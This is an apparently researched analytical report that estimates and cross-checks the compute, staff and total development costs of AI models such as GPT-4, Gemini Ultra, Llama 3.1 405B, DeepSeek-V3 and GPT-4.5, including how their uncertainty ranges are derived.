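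Gemini Ultra has the highest staff share, 49%, but Cottier and colleagues doubt that this figure is typical. Google's report lists 941 contributors, more than three times as many as OpenAI's report does. The list may be longer partly because Google credits contributors more generously. The report also covers the whole Gemini family, but the estimate assigns the staff cost to Ultra.

Because the contributor list is long, Cottier and colleagues assumed different workloads for different types of contributor. They assumed a median of about 1% of full-time work for the 428 people listed simply as "Contributors". That equals only about four full-time employees, so even if the assumption is wrong by half, the total hardly changes. Nearly all of the staff cost comes from the other 513 people, so any serious overestimate would have to be in their workloads.

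### Totals for the two models

The paper shows the total development costs only on a chart, but its percentages allow a rough reconstruction. Hardware makes up 47% to 64% of the total across the four models. For GPT-4, that gives

> $90 million ÷ 0.64 ≈ $140 million
>
> $90 million ÷ 0.47 ≈ $190 million

The lower total is more likely. After a few million dollars for electricity, it leaves about $45 million for staff, which is close to the $38 million above. The higher total would require about $90 million for staff, enough for nearly five years at $19 million a year.

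For Gemini Ultra, 2.2 times the $30 million final run is $66 million. If staff are 49% of the total, this computing is the other 51%:

> $66 million ÷ 0.51 ≈ $130 million, of which staff ≈ $63 million

GPT-4 again costs more, but the totals are so close that a different guess about TPU prices or staff time would reverse the order.

The staff share also depends on whether hardware is amortized or rented, because amortized hardware costs less. At the AI Index's rental prices, 2.2 times the computing of the final run would cost $172 million for GPT-4 and $420 million for Gemini Ultra. The same staff costs would then be about 21% of the total for GPT-4 and 13% for Gemini Ultra. Much of Gemini Ultra's 49% staff share therefore comes from the low estimate of what Google's chips cost.

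Company accounts show a lower staff share than the paper does. Epoch AI has compiled spending figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI developers that had to publish detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax spent $142 million on research computing and $48 million on staff, so staff made up 25% of the two combined. Z.ai spent $183 million on research computing and $72 million on staff in the first half of 2025, which puts its staff share at 28%. These percentages include employees outside research, so the share for R&D staff alone would be smaller. Both companies mainly rent their computing, which may explain much of the difference from the paper.

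Anthropic's accounts are not public. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing in 2025 and $2.9 billion on staff and other non-computing expenses. Epoch AI can't separate staff costs from the other expenses, so staff costs were at most 41% of the $7 billion total.

### What Altman may have counted

According to TechSpot, Altman said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million but did not elaborate. The next table compares the possible meanings of his figure with the estimates. In the rental rows, the final-run figures of $63 million and $78 million are multiplied by 2.2.

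| What Altman may have meant | Estimate | More than $100M? |
|---|---|---|
| Final run, amortized | $40M | no |
| Final run, rental | $63M–$78M | only with a higher price or more chip-hours |
| All development compute, amortized | $90M | only with a higher multiplier |
| All development compute, rental | $139M–$172M | yes |
| All development compute and staff, amortized | $140M–$190M | yes |
| All development compute and staff, rental | $180M–$220M | yes |

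If Altman meant the final run alone, OpenAI must have paid more per chip-hour or used more chip-hours than outsiders think. At 57 million chip-hours, it would have had to pay more than $1.75 for each, well over the $1.36 that Microsoft listed for a three-year contract. A customer of OpenAI's size is unlikely to have paid that much, but the run may have used more chip-hours. At $1.37 each, 73 million would be enough, and 25,000 chips would take 122 days to supply them. That is longer than the leaked range of 90 to 100 days, but 73 million chip-hours is well within the factor-of-3 uncertainty that Cottier and colleagues allow.

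Estimates pass $100 million more easily if they count all development compute. Starting from the AI Index's $78 million, total compute only has to be at least 1.3 times that of the final run, which has a probability of about 93% under Cottier and colleagues' distribution. Starting from Patel and Wong's $63 million, the probability of passing $100 million is about 81%. On an amortized basis, total compute has to be more than 2.5 times that of the final run, which has a probability of only about 36%.

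OpenAI rented its computing from Microsoft, so its chief executive was more likely thinking of the cloud bills than of an economist's depreciation formula, which favors the rental figures. But his remark doesn't show whether he was including experiments or staff, and since he gave only a minimum, even the half-billion-dollar estimate is compatible with what he said.

### Final runs as a share of company spending

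Evidence published since the Cottier paper suggests that final runs account for a small part of what AI companies spend on research and training compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on such compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final runs of released models.

The $5 billion comes from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so spending for the last quarter of that year is projected. The documents list $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumes two years and doubles the research figure to $2 billion. If the cost is spread over three years, the total is $6 billion and the final runs' share falls from about 10% to 8%. Without any adjustment, the total is $4 billion and the share is 12%.

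The $500 million figure is less certain, because OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about the individual runs. For GPT-4.5, the largest of the models, Epoch AI multiplied guesses about the cluster, the duration and the hourly price. For the others, it started from ranges of compute, and the top of the range for the video model Sora Turbo is 100 times the bottom.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) repeats the comparison for MiniMax and Z.ai. It takes each company's research computing bill from its listing documents and estimates the cost of its final runs from the compute used to train its models, assuming $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

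| Company | Spending period | Research computing | Share of final runs | Total ÷ final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5B | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141M | 22.6% | 4.4 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216M | 12.3% | 8.1 |

MiniMax's share for final runs is the least certain of the three. Much of it comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run Denain and Wu estimate cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to 12.2%, but this is too low because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Denain and Wu also count $141 million as twelve months of spending, while Epoch AI's breakdown lists almost the same amount for only the last nine of those months. If the nine-month period is correct, MiniMax spent more over the full year, and final runs were a smaller share of the total.

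Z.ai's total covers only computing bought from other companies. Z.ai also owns some hardware, so its final runs probably account for less than 12.3% of the true total.

Denain and Wu also assume lower utilization for reinforcement learning than for initial training, but they give it as 5–20% in the text and 1–10% in the appendix. The lower range would make the final runs more expensive and raise their share. Denain and Wu count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as part of the final run, so the shares would be smaller under the narrower definition used for GPT-4.

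### Was the multiplier too low?

All three companies spent more than four times as much on research computing as on final runs, above the top of Cottier and colleagues' range. These ratios compare company-wide research spending with the final runs of every model released in the period, but part of that spending went to basic research, to models that were never released and to models released later.

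When costs are growing, spending on later models can greatly inflate the ratio. Suppose a developer releases one model a year and does the experiments for each model a year before its final run. Each final run costs 2.4 times as much as the last, and the experiments cost 1.2 times as much as the run they prepare for, so the true ratio for each model is 2.2. In a year when the final run costs $100 million, the developer also spends $288 million on experiments for the next model, whose final run will cost $240 million. Its computing spending that year is $388 million, or 3.9 times the cost of the final run. Denain and Wu allow for a delay of one quarter between spending and release, which removes only part of this effect.

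Growth of this kind could account for most of MiniMax's ratio, but not for OpenAI's.

Low utilization in experiments would increase the multiplier for a single model too. Researchers wait between runs, fix errors and restart failed jobs while the company pays for the chips. As Denain and Wu point out, a dollar spent on experiments therefore tends to buy fewer operations than a dollar spent on a final run. Some of the evidence in Cottier and colleagues counts operations, but the paper applies the result to chip-hours. If experiments run at half the utilization of the final run, 2.2 times the operations requires 3.4 times the chip-hours:

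> 1 + 1.2 × 2 = 3.4

GPT-4's hardware cost over its whole development would then be about $124 million instead of $90 million. BLOOM is a partial counterexample. Its final run used 37% of the project's operations and 37% of its energy, so its smaller models apparently did not use much more electricity per operation than the large one.

The four projects the multiplier is based on may also have needed fewer experiments than GPT-4. OPT's developers followed a design that OpenAI had already shown to work. Denain and Wu expect companies that trail the frontier to spend less on exploration for this reason. The higher share that MiniMax spent on final runs fits this expectation, but Z.ai's share does not, so they call the evidence inconclusive.

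OpenAI's finances in 2022 limit how high GPT-4's multiplier could have been. Leaked projections put the company's spending on computing and data that year at $416 million, which is 5.3 times the $78 million rental estimate for the final run. At the 2024 ratio of 10.4, GPT-4 would have cost about $810 million. The $416 million excludes GPT-4 experiments run before 2022, but it includes data, other models and computing for OpenAI's users.

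A multiplier of about 2 to 5 therefore seems more realistic for GPT-4 than one of 1.2 to 4. At rental prices, this puts the cost of all development compute at $156 million to $390 million, excluding staff costs. A competitor that already knew which ideas had worked could skip many of the experiments and spend much less.

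## Tests on models with disclosed chip-hours or spending

OpenAI and Google have not disclosed enough to check the estimates for GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra, but some other developers have published their chip-hours, spending or both. Each disclosure removes an unknown, so researchers can test the rest of the method. Cottier and colleagues compared their estimates with reported costs for Meta's OPT-175B and BigScience's BLOOM.

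### OPT-175B

Meta trained OPT-175B on A100s in Microsoft's cloud between November 2021 and January 2022, and it later released the 114-page logbook of the engineers who kept the run going. Cottier and colleagues took a price of $2,500 an hour for the cluster from the logbook and multiplied it by the training time:

> 793.5 hours × $2,500 ≈ $1.98 million

Their own rental estimate was $1.5 million, about a quarter too low. Their amortized estimate was $700,000, or 65% below Meta's bill. An amortized estimate should be lower than the bill, because Meta rented the chips and its payments covered Microsoft's profit and other costs that amortization leaves out.

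The $1.98 million is partly a calculation too. Lockwood's page *OPT 175B* lists 4.30 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute, a speed of 147 teraFLOP/s per chip, and either 992 or 1,024 chips. With 1,024 chips, those inputs give

> 4.30 × 10²³ ÷ (147 × 10¹² × 1,024 × 3,600) ≈ 793.5 hours

The figures match to four digits, so 793.5 hours (about 33 days) is apparently how long the run would have taken without interruptions. The actual run lasted 63 days by the calendar, or 56 according to Susan Zhang, one of the developers. If Meta paid $2,500 an hour for the whole period, it spent $3.4 million to $3.8 million, and the rental estimate was too low by a factor of 2.2 to 2.5.

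Both figures in the original comparison use the same chip-hours, so it tests only the price per chip-hour. Meta's $2,500 an hour works out to $2.44 per chip-hour, while the $1.5 million estimate implies about $1.85. Cottier and colleagues suggest that the cluster cost more per hour than its chip count would indicate, or that the developers' approximate figure was too high. Meta also used the 80 GB version of the A100, which may have rented for more than the 40 GB version.

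### BLOOM

BLOOM's final run used 1,161,261 A100-hours. The project's budget of about $3 million also covered experiments. Cottier and colleagues estimated a rental cost of $1.99 million and an amortized cost of $0.8 million. The full budget is 1.5 times the rental estimate and 3.8 times the amortized estimate.

The estimates cover only the final run, though, so the budget has to be divided before the comparison is fair. Cottier and colleagues gave the final run the same share of the €3 million grant as it had of the project's energy:

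> 37.24% × €3 million ≈ €1.1 million, or about $1.2 million

This reverses the result. The rental estimate is now too high by a factor of 1.7, and the amortized estimate is too low by a factor of 1.5. Cottier and colleagues conclude that the amortized method comes closer, but in that sentence they give its result as $900,000 instead of $800,000, without explaining the change. The $900,000 figure is too low by a factor of only 1.3, whereas with $800,000 the two estimates are off by almost the same ratio.

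The final run's share of the budget may also have been smaller than its 37% share of the energy, because chips waiting between experiments draw less power but still cost money. If its share of the budget was 30%, the run would have cost about $970,000, close to the higher amortized figure.

The size of the budget is also uncertain. BLOOM's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, gives the cost of the whole project as the equivalent of $2 million to $5 million in cloud computing. The final run's 37% share of that is $0.7 million to $1.9 million. Both amortized figures fall within this range, and the rental figure is just above it.

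The next table converts all these costs to prices per chip-hour.

| | OPT-175B | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 0.81 million | 1.16 million |
| Reported cost of the final run | $1.98M | $1.2M |
| Reported cost per chip-hour | $2.44 | $1.03 |
| Rental estimate per chip-hour | $1.85 | $1.71 |
| Amortized estimate per chip-hour | $0.86 | $0.69 or $0.78 |

The two projects used the same type of chip at about the same time, but one apparently paid 2.4 times as much per hour as the other, so no single A100 price could have been within a factor of 1.5 of both. The rental method's estimates were off by factors of 1.3 and 1.7 in opposite directions, which is about as well as a method based on public prices could do.

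That is mildly reassuring about prices, but it can't validate an estimate for GPT-4. Both tests started from known chip-hours, and chip-hours are the most uncertain input when a developer doesn't disclose them. GPT-4 also used roughly 50 to 70 times as many chip-hours as these two research projects, which cost a few million dollars, and it was trained under a private arrangement between OpenAI and its main investor.

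### Chip-hours calculated from FLOP

Models with published chip-hours can be used to test the step from FLOP to chip-hours, which the OPT and BLOOM comparisons do not include. The estimates in the following table are calculated from each model's size and amount of training text, assuming 40% utilization.

The chip-hours for the three Llama models come from Meta's model card, which gives the training text as "15T+" tokens. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists the inputs for Apertus-70B, an open model trained on H200 chips. The row for DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, covers only the initial training. All the chips have the H100's peak speed of 989 teraFLOP/s in the 16-bit format.

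| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Estimate at 40% | Disclosed chip-hours | Implied utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 26 million | 30.8 million | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 2.3 million | 2.66 million | 35% |
| Apertus-70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 4.4 million | 6 million | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 4.4 million | 7.0 million | 25% |
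| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 0.5 million | 1.46 million | 14% |

The estimate is too low for all five models. It is off by less than 20% for Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, by a factor of 1.6 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, and by a factor of almost 3 for the smallest model. Assuming 33% would have given estimates that were close for Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 but still too low for the other three.

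For Llama 3.1 405B, the implied average utilization of 33% is below the 38–41% that Meta reported, probably because the disclosed hours include interruptions and training stages that the formula doesn't count. All five models are well below the 57% that Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 imply in a 16-bit format.

Developers can also count chip-hours differently. MiniMax reported about 258,048 H800 chip-hours for the reinforcement learning of its M1 model, which equals 512 chips × 21 days × 24 hours, so the figure includes every hour of three calendar weeks. The figure for OPT-175B apparently excludes all downtime.

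### Llama 3.1 405B

With the chip-hours known, a rental estimate depends only on the price. Stanford HAI gives a cost of $170 million for Llama 3.1 405B in the 2025 AI Index, based on cloud rental prices from Epoch AI. Dividing by Meta's chip-hours gives

> $170 million ÷ 30.84 million ≈ $5.51 per chip-hour

That is far above the prices Epoch AI used elsewhere for the same chip in the same year. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI probably trained from May to September 2024, Epoch AI assumed $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour and described $2 as the general industry trend.

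| Price per H100-hour | Cost of Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|
| $1.50 | $46M |
| $2.00 | $62M |
| $3.00 | $93M |
| $5.51 (implied by the AI Index) | $170M |

A different count of hours is unlikely to explain the gap. Meta's model card gives 39.3 million chip-hours for all three sizes of Llama 3.1 together, and dividing $170 million by even that total gives $4.33 per chip-hour. At $2 per chip-hour, $170 million would buy 85 million chip-hours, nearly three times what Meta disclosed for the run.

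The likelier cause is the rule for choosing a price. The rule counts back from the model's release in July 2024, which puts Meta's procurement in early 2024. But the price database described in the Cottier paper ends in 2023, and the H100 came out in September 2022. Unless Epoch AI had since added newer prices, the closest match would have been a list price from the chip's first 15 months on the market. Unlike Google or OpenAI, Meta also has no obvious cloud provider whose prices the rule could use, so the researchers may have had to use a less suitable price.

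The price may also have been for customers who made no commitment. Google's no-commitment price for the A100 was 2.7 times Microsoft's price with a three-year commitment. Dividing $5.51 by 2.7 gives $2.04, almost exactly the industry trend, though this may be a coincidence. Under either explanation, the $170 million figure reflects list prices, which a customer renting 16,000 chips for 80 days could probably have negotiated down. Cottier and colleagues found that such prices were negotiable when they asked cloud providers for quotes.

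Meta operates its own data centers, so it may not have paid rent. As an estimate of rental cost, $62 million (range $46 million to $93 million) is more consistent with Epoch AI's other work than $170 million is.

The lower figure also reverses the AI Index's ranking of Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4. The 2025 edition puts GPT-4 at $79 million and Llama at more than twice that. At $2 per chip-hour, Llama cost less than GPT-4, although it used about 1.7 times as much computing. That result would fit the trend in hardware prices, since Meta trained Llama about two years after GPT-4 was trained.

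### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek published both the chip-hours and the price, so the arithmetic leaves nothing to guess. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) divides the training of the model, which ran on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, into three stages:

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training | 2,664,000 | $5.328M |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238M |
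| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $0.010M |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576M |

The $2 is an assumed rental price, not one DeepSeek says it paid. The report also states that the total covers only the "official training" and excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data.

DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the output of one of its R1 models, which reason step by step before they answer. The 5,000 hours in the smallest row don't include the cost of training that R1 model. Two of V3's main design features came from DeepSeek-V2, so V3 also benefited from research that DeepSeek had already paid for.

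*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that some readers doubted the chip-hours themselves. The number is plausible for a model of this size, because it implies an ordinary utilization of 35%. If utilization had been 20%, the initial training would have taken 4.6 million chip-hours and cost $9.2 million at $2 per chip-hour. Anyone can count the parameters, since DeepSeek released the model, but the amount of training text is harder to check because only DeepSeek knows it.

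*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas for the cost of training and, as in the previous tests, predicted the chip-hours more accurately than the price per chip-hour. It predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours, 10% below the reported total. Its cost prediction of $2.9 million was about half of DeepSeek's because it assumed roughly $1.16 per chip-hour instead of $2.

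The reported hours could still be somewhat too low. DeepSeek says that each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, and its total of 2,664,000 is exactly that rate multiplied by 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek may have calculated the total from a typical speed, which would leave out downtime. It reports that the run was very stable and never had to return to an earlier save, so any omitted downtime is probably much smaller than for OPT-175B.

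DeepSeek is not the only developer whose final run cost a few million dollars. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists 2.1 million H100-hours for gpt-oss, a smaller model from OpenAI that anyone can download. The table gives no cost, but at $2 per H100-hour the run would cost $4.2 million.

The hourly price also distorts comparisons with American models. Llama 3.1 405B used 11 times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek-V3, but it appears to have cost 30 times as much when the AI Index's estimate of $170 million is compared with DeepSeek's $5.576 million. The remaining factor of 2.7 comes from pricing Llama's chip-hours at $5.51 each and DeepSeek-V3's at $2.

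### The dispute over DeepSeek's spending

The $6 million figure made headlines in January 2025. In *DeepSeek Debates*, published by SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) said the figure was wrong as a training cost and compared it to one item on a product's bill of materials. They estimated that DeepSeek had invested more than $500 million in GPUs. They put its total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million.

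These figures cover all of DeepSeek's hardware, not just the chips used to train V3. Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including about 10,000 H800s. DeepSeek shared them with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that created and financed it, and the two used them for trading, research, training and serving users. The V3 training run used 2,048 chips, about 4% of the total, for about 57 days.

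SemiAnalysis's totals are in fact compatible with DeepSeek's price. If the $1.6 billion and the $944 million cover 50,000 chips for four years (an assumption), each chip-hour cost

> $2.544 billion ÷ (50,000 × 8,760 × 4) ≈ $1.45

At that rate, V3's 2.788 million hours cost $4.0 million. Spreading the hardware cost over three years instead of four raises the rate to $1.94 an hour and the total to $5.4 million, nearly the same as DeepSeek's own number. Idle hours would raise both estimates. Patel and colleagues object that the $6 million figure omits the total cost of owning the hardware, but a market rental price already includes a share of that cost.

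Their objection about research is stronger. They report that one of DeepSeek's main innovations, a way of reducing the memory a model needs while it answers, took a team several months to develop. Meta's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* says that experiments can in some cases take ten times as many resources as the final model. Multiplying the cost of V3's final run by 2.2 to 10 gives $12 million to $56 million. DeepSeek also had about 150 employees, who would cost $15 million a year at a hypothetical average of $100,000 each, almost three times the cost of computing for the final run.

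The table starts from the same 2.788 million chip-hours and changes first the basis, then the scope. Its figure of $32,000 per chip is SemiAnalysis's $1.6 billion divided by 50,000 chips.

| What the figure counts | Cost basis | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Value the chips lost during the run, if they were new | amortized, without electricity | $3.3M |
| Official training of V3 | rental at $2 | $5.6M |
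| V3 with experiments, at 2.2 to 10 times the final run | rental at $2 | $12M–$56M |
| The 2,048 chips used for V3, with their servers | purchase | $66M |
| GPUs of DeepSeek and High-Flyer | purchase | more than $500M |
| Servers of DeepSeek and High-Flyer | purchase | $1.6B |
| The same servers and their operation | purchase and operating costs | $2.5B |

The largest amount is about 450 times DeepSeek's figure. Pricing a chip-hour at $1.50 to $3 instead of $2 gives a rental cost of only $4.2 million to $8.4 million. Nearly all of the gap therefore comes from differences in cost basis and scope, and both figures can be correct for what they cover.

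News coverage often treated the figures as competing estimates of the same cost. TechSpot contrasted SemiAnalysis's company-wide numbers with "the claimed $5.5 million figure", though it also reported that this was only a small part of the total. The headline of TweakTown's *DeepSeek misled the AI market* puts training costs "in the billions not millions". That would mean counting every server the company and its parent had, including those the hedge fund used for trading, as a cost of training one model.

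Stanford HAI handles the dispute more carefully. It gives the cost of DeepSeek-V3 as "about $6 million" and adds in a footnote that some reports put the development cost much higher when they include salaries, capital spending and research. But it describes those reports as disputing the stated cost, even though DeepSeek had said from the start that its figure excluded research.

TweakTown also attributes the $5 million to R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3 and released in January 2025. The published $5.576 million is for V3 alone. Patel and colleagues pointed out that the original R1 paper did not report how much computing R1 had needed. They expected the amount to be considerable because DeepSeek had to generate training data as well as run the reinforcement learning.

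## What uncertainty range each figure should carry

An uncertainty range describes how far an estimate of one defined quantity, such as the rental cost of a final training run, may be from the true value. DeepSeek's $5.6 million and SemiAnalysis's $2.5 billion cover different costs, so the gap between them is not an uncertainty range.

More information narrows a figure's uncertainty range but doesn't remove a difference in definition. If OpenAI published every detail of GPT-4's final run, outsiders could calculate its amortized cost and its rental cost far more accurately, and the two would still differ. The published figures, $40 million and $78 million, average $59 million, which estimates neither the value the hardware lost nor the rent a customer would have paid.

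If $191 million is the best estimate of Gemini Ultra's rental cost, there is about an even chance that the true rental cost was higher. The range "$30 million to $191 million" excludes that possibility, so it is not a confidence interval.

### The published ranges

Cottier and colleagues calculated their ranges with a simulation. They first gave each input a 90% range based on the data they had. For example, the multiplier that converts a chip's price into its share of the server's cost ranged from 1.54 to 1.69 in their data, and another cost breakdown implied about 1.4. They used a wider range, 1.3 to 2.1, which includes all of these values.

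The simulation then drew a random value for every input, calculated the cost and repeated the process many times. Most inputs had log-normal distributions, but the depreciation rate and utilization had normal distributions, which are symmetric in differences instead of ratios. The researchers divided all the results by the median to express the middle 90% as a range of multiples that applies to any estimate made with the same method.

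| Cost basis | Chips | 90% range | Applied to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | GPUs | 0.5 to 2 times | GPT-4: $400M–$1.6B |
| Purchase | TPUs | 0.2 to 4 times | Gemini Ultra: about $120M–$2.4B |
| Amortized, with electricity | GPUs | 0.3 to 4 times | GPT-4: $12M–$160M |
| Amortized, with electricity | TPUs | 0.2 to 5 times | Gemini Ultra: $6M–$150M |

The purchase cost of Gemini Ultra's hardware, about $590 million, is reconstructed here from 57,000 chips at $10,400 each, including their servers and network.

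Rounding may be the only reason the amortized range for GPUs looks lopsided. A factor of 3.7 in each direction would give multiples of 0.27 and 3.7, which round to 0.3 and 4. Without rounding, GPT-4's range would be $11 million to $148 million.

The purchase ranges are narrower because they don't depend on chip-hours, but they may be too narrow. The researchers consider GPU prices accurate to within a factor of 2. Adding the uncertainty in the server multiplier raises that to about 2.1, so the published factor of 2 leaves almost no room for error in the number of chips. SemiAnalysis has published counts of both 20,000 and 25,000 chips for GPT-4.

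The paper gives no range for rental costs, so the AI Index's $78 million and $191 million have no published range at all.

The amortized ranges can be checked against only two models, OPT-175B and BLOOM. OPT's reported cost was 2.8 times the amortized estimate and BLOOM's was 1.5 times, so both fall within the range of 0.3 to 4 times the estimate. This is weak support, because a method whose ranges contained the true cost only half the time would still pass both checks one time in four.

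### How errors combine

The two inputs that matter most to an amortized estimate are chip-hours, with a factor of 3, and the price of the chip, with a factor of 2 for GPUs. Multiplying them gives the worst case, 6. For independent errors, adding the squares of the logarithms gives

> exp √((ln 3)² + (ln 2)²) ≈ 3.7

This nearly matches the simulation's result, so the other inputs add little uncertainty. For TPUs, a factor of 4 for the chip gives 5.9 instead of the published 5. Rounding may again explain some of the difference, since a factor of 3.5 for the chip would give 5.3.

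Independence means that an error in one input carries no information about the error in the other. When it does, the formula needs another term. With a = ln 3, b = ln 2 and a correlation of ρ between the errors, the combined factor is

> exp √(a² + b² + 2ρab)

| Correlation between the errors | Combined factor |
|---|---|
| −1 | 1.5 |
| −0.5 | 2.6 |
| 0 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 6 |

Errors in two inputs can be positively correlated if both inputs come from the same source. GPT-4's chip count and training duration both come from the SemiAnalysis leak, and a source who exaggerated the size of the project might have inflated both. Errors can also be negatively correlated. If a developer used a newer chip than the estimator assumed, an estimate that starts from FLOP will have too many chip-hours at too low a price, and the errors will partly cancel. Large customers also tend to negotiate lower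 prices, so someone who underestimates the size of a cluster may overestimate the price of each chip-hour.

The same error can also affect the estimates for several models, which matters when an estimator adds up several runs. Denain and Wu simulated the final runs of MiniMax and Z.ai with 50,000 random draws. In each draw they used one price and one level of utilization for all the models, because they think both depend mostly on the market or the period. Their estimate of 12.2% for the share of final runs at MiniMax, excluding the Hailuo models, has a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%.

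That is a factor of 1.9. Their assumptions about price and utilization alone make the cost of a single model uncertain by a factor of about 2, so adding up many models barely narrowed the range. If the errors had been independent, the total for four equally expensive models would have been uncertain by a factor of only about 1.4.

### GPT-4.5

For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, Epoch AI had more evidence about the cluster and the length of the run than about the training compute, so it started from the hardware and gave each input a low and a high value. The true value has a 10% chance of being below the low value and a 10% chance of being above the high one. The middle value in the table is the geometric mean of the two.

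| Input | Low | High | Middle | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 | 63,000 | satellite images of Microsoft's cluster in Goodyear, Arizona, and an outside estimate |
| Days | 90 | 165 | 122 | the run probably began in May and ended in September |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 | $2.12 | general industry price of about $2 |

Multiplying all the low values together, and then all the high ones, gives a very wide range:

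> 40,000 × 90 × 24 × $1.50 ≈ $130 million
>
> 100,000 × 165 × 24 × $3.00 ≈ $1.2 billion

If the three inputs are independent, the chance that all of them exceed their high values is 1 in 1,000. If they are also log-normal, the range from $130 million to $1.2 billion has about a 97% chance of containing the true cost, even though each input's range has only an 80% chance of containing its true value.

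The middle values give a cost of about $390 million. Each input's factor is the square root of its high value divided by its low value, and combining them gives

> exp √((ln 1.58)² + (ln 1.35)² + (ln 1.41)²) ≈ 1.9

The 80% range is about $205 million to $750 million. The 90% range extends a factor of 2.3 on either side of the central estimate, from about $170 million to $900 million. Epoch AI uses both 80% and 90% ranges, which aren't directly comparable.

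Not knowing the size of the cluster accounts for about half of the uncertainty, measured as variance on a log scale. If OpenAI disclosed only the number of chips, the 80% uncertainty factor would fall from 1.9 to 1.6. Disclosing only the price would lower it to 1.7.

The median of this distribution is $390 million, but the mean is about $450 million, because the high outcomes are further from the middle in dollars than the low ones. Two people could publish different numbers from the same simulation if one reported the median and the other the mean. Epoch AI's own figure is reportedly about $400 million. That fits its estimate of roughly $500 million for all of OpenAI's final runs in 2024, most of which would then have gone to GPT-4.5.

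The Wall Street Journal reported a similar amount before the model came out, in *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (Seetharaman, 2024), an article about a model code-named Orion. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future*, the Journal put the cost of a six-month training run at roughly half a billion dollars, based on public and private estimates. OpenAI did not disclose the number.

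The half-billion figure is for Orion, which the article described as GPT-5 but OpenAI released as GPT-4.5. In a post of February 12, 2025, which Simon Willison's Weblog (2025) quotes, Altman called GPT-4.5 "the model we called Orion internally". Fortune (2025) also reported that Orion was GPT-4.5. The model that OpenAI later released as GPT-5 was a separate product, so the figure should not be attached to it.

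The Journal's figure is compatible with Epoch AI's inputs. At $2 per chip-hour, $500 million buys 250 million chip-hours, enough to run 57,000 chips for six months. The chip count is well within Epoch AI's range, though six months is longer than its high value of 165 days. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI did at least two large training runs for Orion. If each cost $500 million, the total was at least $1 billion, though only one could have been the final training run.

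Another of Epoch AI's estimates is much lower. Its list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, inferred from benchmark scores. At 40% utilization, that would take 45 million H100-hours and cost about $90 million at $2 an hour. The middle values for the hardware give 185 million chip-hours, four times as many, and even the low values give 86 million.

The hardware estimate is probably more accurate. The benchmark method underestimates the compute of inefficient models, and GPT-4.5 may have been one. PYMNTS reported that the model, then code-named Orion, fell short of its researchers' hopes. A fourfold error is also within the benchmark method's 90% interval. Combining the compute from one Epoch AI page with the cost from another will give a misleading price per operation.

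### Ranges by type of evidence

A figure based on disclosed chip-hours should carry a narrower range than one inferred from benchmark scores. The factors in the next table are this report's judgment, based on the tests and revisions described so far, and no publisher has proposed them. They are intended to give 90% ranges, but other reasonable assumptions would change them somewhat.

| Evidence | Example | Factor for chip-hours | Factor for rental cost | Factor for amortized cost |
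|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed chip-hours | Llama 3.1 405B | 1.2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Leaked chip count and duration | GPT-4 | 2.3 | 3 | 3 |
| In-house chips, with the hardware partly guessed | Gemini Ultra | 3 | 3.5 | 6 |
| Compute inferred from benchmark scores | GPT-4.5, from its scores alone | 5 | 5.5 | 6 |

Even disclosed chip-hours need an uncertainty factor of 1.2, because developers count downtime differently. That factor is too small for a run with as many interruptions as OPT-175B's, which took nearly twice as much calendar time as its reported hours imply. The factor of 2.3 for leaked hardware comes from Epoch AI's interval for GPT-4's compute, and the factor of 3 is the one Cottier and colleagues use for chip-hours in general.

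The figure of 5 for estimates based on benchmark scores is the upper end of Epoch AI's 90% interval for that method's error, and the unknown utilization adds very little to it.

The range in the rental column combines the uncertainty in chip-hours with a factor of 1.8 for the price. Epoch AI's price range for GPT-4.5 implies a 90% factor of about 1.6, while the price errors for OPT-175B and BLOOM suggest about 2, so 1.8 is a compromise. Epoch AI's range for Grok 4, $1.90 to $2.20 per chip-hour, is far smaller and seems too narrow for a developer that hasn't disclosed its price.

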